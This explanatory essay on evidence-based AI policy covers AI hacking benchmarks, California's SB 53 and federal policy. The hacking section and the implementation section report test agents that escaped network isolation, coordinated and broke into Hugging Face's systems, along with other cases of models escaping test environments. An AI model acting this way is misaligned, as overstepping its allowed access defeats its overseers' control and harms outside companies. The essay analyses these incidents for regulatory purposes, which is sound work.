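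### AI-enabled hacking

The mid-2025 *Science* paper listed AI-enabled hacking as a risk with only partial evidence. That evidence has grown quickly since then, so hacking is a good case for working out what a blueprint entry would need.

The baseline is what attackers can do without AI. For *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Song and colleagues divided an attack on a computer system into seven steps and chose 183 publications from more than 500. They rated AI's effect on a four-level scale: no demonstrated effect, research demonstrations, early real-world cases, and large-scale use. In the literature up to August 2025, AI had the largest effect on attacks that deceive people, such as impersonation by fake video. For most of the seven steps, they found mainly research demonstrations. They found no work on using AI to install security fixes.

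In February 2025, Song still described AI's ability to attack machines as limited. In a November talk, speaking as co-director of Berkeley RDI, Song reported that the share of CyberGym's known flaws that Anthropic's models could reproduce in a single try had risen from about 18 to 28 percent within months. Thirty tries per flaw reproduced about 67 percent of them. If every try at every flaw had an independent 28 percent chance of success, thirty tries would have reproduced almost all of them, so some flaws were evidently much harder for the model than others.

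These scores measure what AI can do, rather than what it adds, because they include no comparison with skilled people using ordinary tools. The group's agents also found 35 previously unknown flaws, often for a few dollars, which is a better sign of marginal risk because automated tools had tested the same software for a long time and missed them.

A hypothetical blueprint entry, which neither RDI nor the signatories have proposed, could build on that result. Its trigger might be that a model, with its safeguards off and a fixed budget, finds serious unknown flaws in software that existing tools have already tested thoroughly. The law could then require the developer to isolate the model during tests, let outsiders check the isolation, and give defenders access before general release. The fixed budget keeps a tester from changing the outcome by allowing more tries, and the comparison with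 existing tools ties the trigger to the risk the model adds.

Much stronger evidence emerged by accident in July 2026. According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents in its internal cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on two models, mainly an unreleased research model. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 700 agents that should have been isolated from one another worked together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

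The intrusion shows that AI agents can break into a real company's systems without a person telling them to, so no forecast is needed to establish this. It also exposes a gap in the RDI study, which defines marginal risk as the result of intentional misuse. OpenAI called its models' actions unintended, and Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Applied strictly, the study's definition would exclude the incident.

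Because the harm occurred during testing, a rule triggered only by release would have come too late. The *Science* paper recommends testing before release as a source of evidence, but in this case the testing itself created the danger, so tests need their own safeguards.

Test scores can also be falsely reassuring. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that researchers from UC Berkeley and three other institutions published that May. The two best models in their paper solved 157 and 120 of its 898 tasks, or about 17 and 13 percent. A lawmaker who had set a trigger at 20 percent would have concluded in May that none of the models in the paper had reached it. The research model in the July incident may have scored higher, but even a low average offers little reassurance, because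 an attacker needs only one success.

The aftermath supports the critics on who produces the evidence. According to Willison's chronology, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified itself five days later. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days on site at OpenAI and gave an outside account in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Governments cannot count on such access. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a 2026 survey of 111 national security experts found the US government unable to verify AI companies' claims about their models.

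Whether AI will help attackers more than defenders remains a matter of judgment. In the RDI study, researchers asked experts to place the balance on a scale from 0, where only attackers benefit, to 100, where only defenders do. The average answer was 34 for two years ahead, 44 for five years and 50 for ten. About 29 percent expected defenders to have the advantage even at two years. Only 34 people completed the survey, and the researchers recruited them through colleagues and their networks, so the averages may not represent the field.

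The reasons behind the answers are more useful than the averages. Defenders must fix every flaw because attackers need only one, and Song cited an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to install a fix. But defenders have more money and data, and may get early access to new models. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that AI had historically favored defenders but that future models could change this. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also predicts that attackers will benefit more in the near term.

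The intrusion does not settle this question, because an ordinary criminal does not have an unreleased model, hundreds of coordinated agents and the power to switch off safeguards. It also does not show which response is best. Models that can find flaws help defenders repair them as well as attackers exploit them, so banning such models would protect some systems and leave others unrepaired. Isolating models during tests hinders defenders much less, so by the *c*/*b* rule it needs correspondingly weaker evidence.

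Governments may choose a strong response without settling these questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after that survey closed, on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

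## How the proposals relate to California and federal policy

The researchers who signed the 2024 statement appear repeatedly in the policy work that followed it, but this overlap doesn't show that their proposals influenced policy. Similarities between documents don't show it either, since their authors may have read the same research or answered the same request. Showing influence requires stronger evidence, such as a law that names a report or copies its wording. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, names the report of the state's working group and copies wording from it. No known source makes a similar connection between the 2024 statement, or RDI, and federal policy.

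### The working group and its consultation

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three people to lead a study of frontier models and their risks: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, dean of UC Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (December 2024), they promised a draft early in 2025, a final report by summer, and "a series of stakeholder activities" in between, which might include workshops, remote sessions and written comments.

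The draft came out on March 18, 2025, with an online form for comments, and the final report followed on June 17. Chayes and colleagues describe the form, the more than 60 submissions received through it, and an earlier review by outside experts. They don't mention workshops, so it is unclear whether the group held any or who would have run them.

Seven of the statement's seventeen signatories had a part in the report. Li co-led the group, Bommasani was one of two lead writers, and Song, Percy Liang and Daniel Ho were three of the five senior advisors. Arvind Narayanan and Ion Stoica were among the 24 reviewers of the draft. Stoica had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, while two other reviewers, Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, had supported the bill. Six weeks after the final report, the seventeen signatories published the *Science* article with Chayes, Cuéllar and the report's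 other lead writer, Scott Singer of Carnegie.

The working group was not an RDI body. Newsom requested it, its leaders came from other institutions, and the scholars who helped them did so in an independent capacity. The report lists Song's affiliation only as UC Berkeley.

The report also shares ideas with the 2024 statement. Both recommend judging AI by its marginal risk and ask for more transparency from developers. The shared authors probably account for some of this overlap. But Newsom had already asked the group for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis", as quoted in Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Given that request, the report might well have stressed evidence even with different authors.

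### A wider notion of evidence

The 2024 statement had left open whether evidence must mean harm that has already happened, and the working group decided that it need not. Chayes and colleagues thought the science of testing AI was too immature for anything like medicine's randomized trials, so they accepted other systematic analysis, including historical comparisons, modeling, simulation and red teaming.

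Their best example is the Stern Review, which the British government commissioned. It used economic models to estimate that ignoring climate change could cost 5 percent of economic output a year, and perhaps as much as 20 percent, while reducing emissions would cost about 1 percent. A government could act on those figures long before most of the damage occurred.

However, the comparison makes AI forecasting look more reliable than it is. Climate models rest on well-understood physics and long records of measurement, whereas the group reports that some experts expect large-scale harm from AI within months and others think it is decades away. Neither the report nor the *Science* article sets a standard for how much evidence justifies a law.

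In the three months between the draft and the final version, the group added several paragraphs on new findings. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in case it could help people make weapons. The group concluded that the evidence for weapons risks and loss of control had grown over that time.

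### The group's recommendations

The working group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so policymakers should draw on that knowledge, but outsiders should be able to check the developers' claims. The group did not endorse any particular bill.

The proposals begin with disclosure because companies reveal little. In the 2024 transparency index that the *Science* article also used, developers averaged 31 percent for openness about reducing risks and 15 percent for openness about a model's effects after release. Chayes and colleagues want developers to publish more about how they acquire data, manage risk, protect their models from theft, test them before release and track their use. They argue that much of this would add little burden, since companies already produce the information for internal use.

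Disclosure reveals only what a developer knows, so the group also wants independent evaluation. Thousands of outside researchers are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company employs, and they have less reason to play down what they find. The group recommends a safe harbor that would legally protect evaluators who act in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had requested one in an open letter. The group also asks for a way to send reports of a flaw to every affected company. Nicholas Carlini had described the lack of such a system at the October 2024 workshop on third-party evaluation.

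The group notes that many existing whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts. These laws may not protect an employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy, because the breach may not be illegal. Policymakers could protect a wider range of disclosures and consider covering contractors as well as employees, although the group acknowledges that wider coverage costs companies more.

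It recommends requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, as some cybersecurity systems do. It also recommends starting with a narrow list of reportable events, because too many minor reports can hide the important ones, and having officials revise the list as they learn.

The most technical advice concerns thresholds, the cutoffs that decide whom a rule covers. A threshold can measure the company, the cost of building the model, the model's abilities or its effects on society. The group's default is to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule and then to ask three practical questions:

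- How early can a developer know whether the rule applies?
- How hard is the quantity to measure?
- Can an outsider check the answer?

Defining which companies a rule covers matters because an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many decided it did not. The group advises against using computing power alone to define coverage, since it is a poor guide to how people will use a model. It also distrusts company size as a criterion, because a relatively small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model.

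### Objections from the public

Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of the comments. Chayes and colleagues summarize the criticism without naming anyone and say they still disagree with much of it.

Some commenters objected to the historical chapters, which compare AI with tobacco and fossil fuels. They argued that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing, so they are more cooperative than those industries were. The final report states that it is not suggesting AI companies have the same motives, and that it remains to be seen whether their actions will match their public promises. It keeps the comparison, which is reasonable because the point of the comparison is that a company can hold information the public needs, whatever its motives.

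Others said that the group had not defined an "adverse event" or explained how reporting would work. In response, the group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, but left lawmakers to write it. Some commenters thought computing thresholds were necessary despite their flaws, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The group strengthened its criticism of the thresholds.

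A few commenters doubted that California had the expertise to oversee AI at all, and the group left this question for future inquiry. That was a serious omission, because a call to "verify" has little effect unless someone in government, or someone the government trusts, can do it.

### From the report to SB 53

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of SB 53, names both the working group and its report in its opening findings. Several findings repeat the group's principles almost word for word. The law also includes the group's three practical questions about thresholds as factors that the state's Department of Technology must consider when it advises on whom the law should cover.

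Wiener expanded the bill on July 9, 2025, three weeks after the report, and credited the group's recommendations. The *Science* article came out on July 31, so it cannot have inspired those amendments.

| Subject | Working group's recommendation | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish risks, safeguards, security measures and test results | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their risk assessments at each release |
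| Data and effects on society | Disclose how developers acquire data and how people use models | No requirement |
| Independent evaluation | Outside evaluation, with a safe harbor for researchers | Large developers describe their use of outside evaluators; no required audit and no safe harbor |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Covers such dangers, but only for employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
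| Incidents | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger; the public may report too |
| Thresholds | Match the rule's purpose; avoid computing power alone; update regularly | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue; yearly advice on updates |

The state followed the working group's advice closely on incident reporting but only loosely on independent evaluation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists what Wiener removed in September to satisfy opponents. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, protected contractors and let the attorney general adjust whom the law covered. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which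 is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as three key instruments of transparency, but the corresponding finding in the law omits third-party evaluations.

The thresholds also depart from the group's advice. The law defines frontier models by computing power alone and uses revenue to determine which developers have the heavier duties. A small company with a dangerous model above the computing threshold would have to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but its release report could contain little more than a contact address, a date and a list of languages and uses. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may need further legislation.

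The law is stricter about marginal risk than some developers are in practice. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It excludes risks from information already public from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot use an earlier AI model as the baseline for this exclusion, which prevents successive comparisons that make each new model's added risk look small.

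Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), the three co-leads say that the law "moves us towards" their principles, which is a fair description because the law had lost its audit requirement. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

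### How implementation stands

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an early test of the law. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer, outside a test designed to produce such behavior, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company's systems without injuring anyone can fall outside all four. The September 2025 amendments had limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm, so the law produces less evidence about near misses, which are often the most useful warnings.

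The fullest study of the law's implementation is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which Carnegie published in November with Singer as lead writer. It describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because the law requires companies to produce information that can guide later policy. But the usefulness of that information depends on many decisions left to implementation, including how detailed a company's safety framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also say California needs stronger independent evaluation, fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research.

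Song was on the study's advisory group, and Cuéllar was one of the writers. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, which the law regulates, and another writer has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Such moves bring expertise to both companies and government, but they make it harder to find verifiers with no stake in the result.

There will be little public evidence of how well the law works until 2027. The law requires annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports starting on January 1 of that year, and the Department of Technology's first advice on thresholds is due by the same date.

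On September 18, Newsom told California agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, two new laws address the lack of audits. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. Lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do (News From The States, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*), so the immaturity that commenters described in 2025 is still a practical obstacle.

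In November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended going much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the agency's proposals: baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Most of these proposals would need new legislation. The four experts who advised on them included Alondra Nelson, who signed the 2024 statement, and Gillian Hadfield, who had reviewed the working group's draft.

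SB 1047 had included both audits and shutdowns. The governor's office now justifies them by citing dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments, so evidence seems to have changed the state's position. This still falls short of the conditional response that the 2024 signatories wanted, because California began to work out its response only after the incidents had happened, instead of agreeing beforehand what they would trigger.

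### Federal policy

The researchers' federal proposals relied mostly on existing laws and agencies. In the *Science* article, they pointed to the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, or Evidence Act, which requires federal agencies to plan what evidence they need and how to gather it. They also wanted legal protection for independent researchers and government-backed testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

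On taking office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later, he signed an order that made American leadership in AI the priority and called for an action plan.

The resulting AI Action Plan, published on July 23, overlaps with some of the researchers' proposals. It assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and called for a better science of AI evaluation. The *Science* article came out eight days later, so it cannot have influenced the plan. The 2024 statement could have, but no known source shows that it did, and the Biden administration had already supported government testing.

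The sharper conflict was over state laws. Congress considered a budget provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1, as State Senator Scott Wiener noted when expanding SB 53. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and by November 2026 California's laws were among its targets, according to Moses.

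Under SB 53, California can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the federal government blocked such state laws without replacing them, it would also end the disclosures they produce, leaving federal policymakers with less evidence for any rules they later wrote.

Federal opposition to state AI rules has not stopped other states from passing them so far. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired them. The working group's influence therefore extends beyond California, although only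 indirectly.

Federal policy moved closer to pre-release testing in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Early access could provide the kind of evidence the researchers had asked for, provided the testers publish their test conditions and results. No known source links the framework to the 2024 statement, the *Science* article or RDI.
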